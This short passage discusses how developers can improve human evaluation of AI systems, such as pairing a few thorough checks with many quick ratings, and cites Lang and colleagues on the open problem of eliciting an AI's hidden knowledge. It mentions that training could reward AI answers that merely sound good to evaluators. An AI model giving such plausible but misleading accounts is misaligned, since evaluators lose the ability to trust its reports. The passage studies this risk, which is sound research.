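Developers don't need to model evaluators' beliefs as precisely if they give evaluators more information. A developer could pay for a few thorough checks and combine them with many quick ratings. Evaluators could also question the AI system about what it did, but they would be judging its answers too, so training could reward answers that merely sound good. Lang and colleagues note that getting an AI system to reveal what it knows about the hidden part of a situation is an unsolved problem.
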